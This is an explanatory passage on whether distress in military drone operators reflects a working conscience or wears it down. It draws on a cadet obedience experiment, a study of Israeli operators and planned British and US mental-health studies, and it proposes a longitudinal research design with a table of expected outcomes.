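It is unclear whether distress preserves conscience or weakens it. The Belgian cadets who felt worse about giving shocks refused more often, but the experiment measured brief discomfort rather than years of guilt. Gal and colleagues studied 41 Israeli drone operators and found more symptoms of depression among those with over three years in the job (an average of 5.69 on a 63-point scale, against 2.58 for the others). If operators grew numb over time, the more experienced group should have had fewer symptoms. But both averages were in the normal range, the less experienced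 group had only 12 people, and the researchers suggest that career burnout could be the cause.

To distinguish between the possible explanations, which predict different results, researchers would have to follow the same operators for several years, starting in training. They could measure distress and moral disengagement every few months and plant harmless technical faults alongside false targets in the operators' work.

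| What researchers would see | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| After a bad strike, distressed operators stop more false targets but no more valid ones | Conscience is still working |
| Distressed operators later stop fewer false targets, and their moral disengagement scores rise | Distress has worn conscience down |
| Operators miss false targets and technical faults alike | Fatigue or boredom |
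| Operators stop more targets of every kind, valid ones included | Lost confidence or excessive caution |
| Individuals don't change, but the unit stops fewer false targets | The objectors have left |

In 2020, the Independent Medical Expert Group recommended a long-term study of British crews, including the effect of killing on their mental health. In the United States, Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to study crews' mental health. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the study is to assess how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among drone operators and analysts. A single count of distressed people couldn't distinguish between the explanations in the table. To do that, the Pentagon would also have to follow people who leave and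 examine how their health relates to the strikes they stopped or let through. Crews would need a guarantee that they won't lose their flying status for answering honestly.
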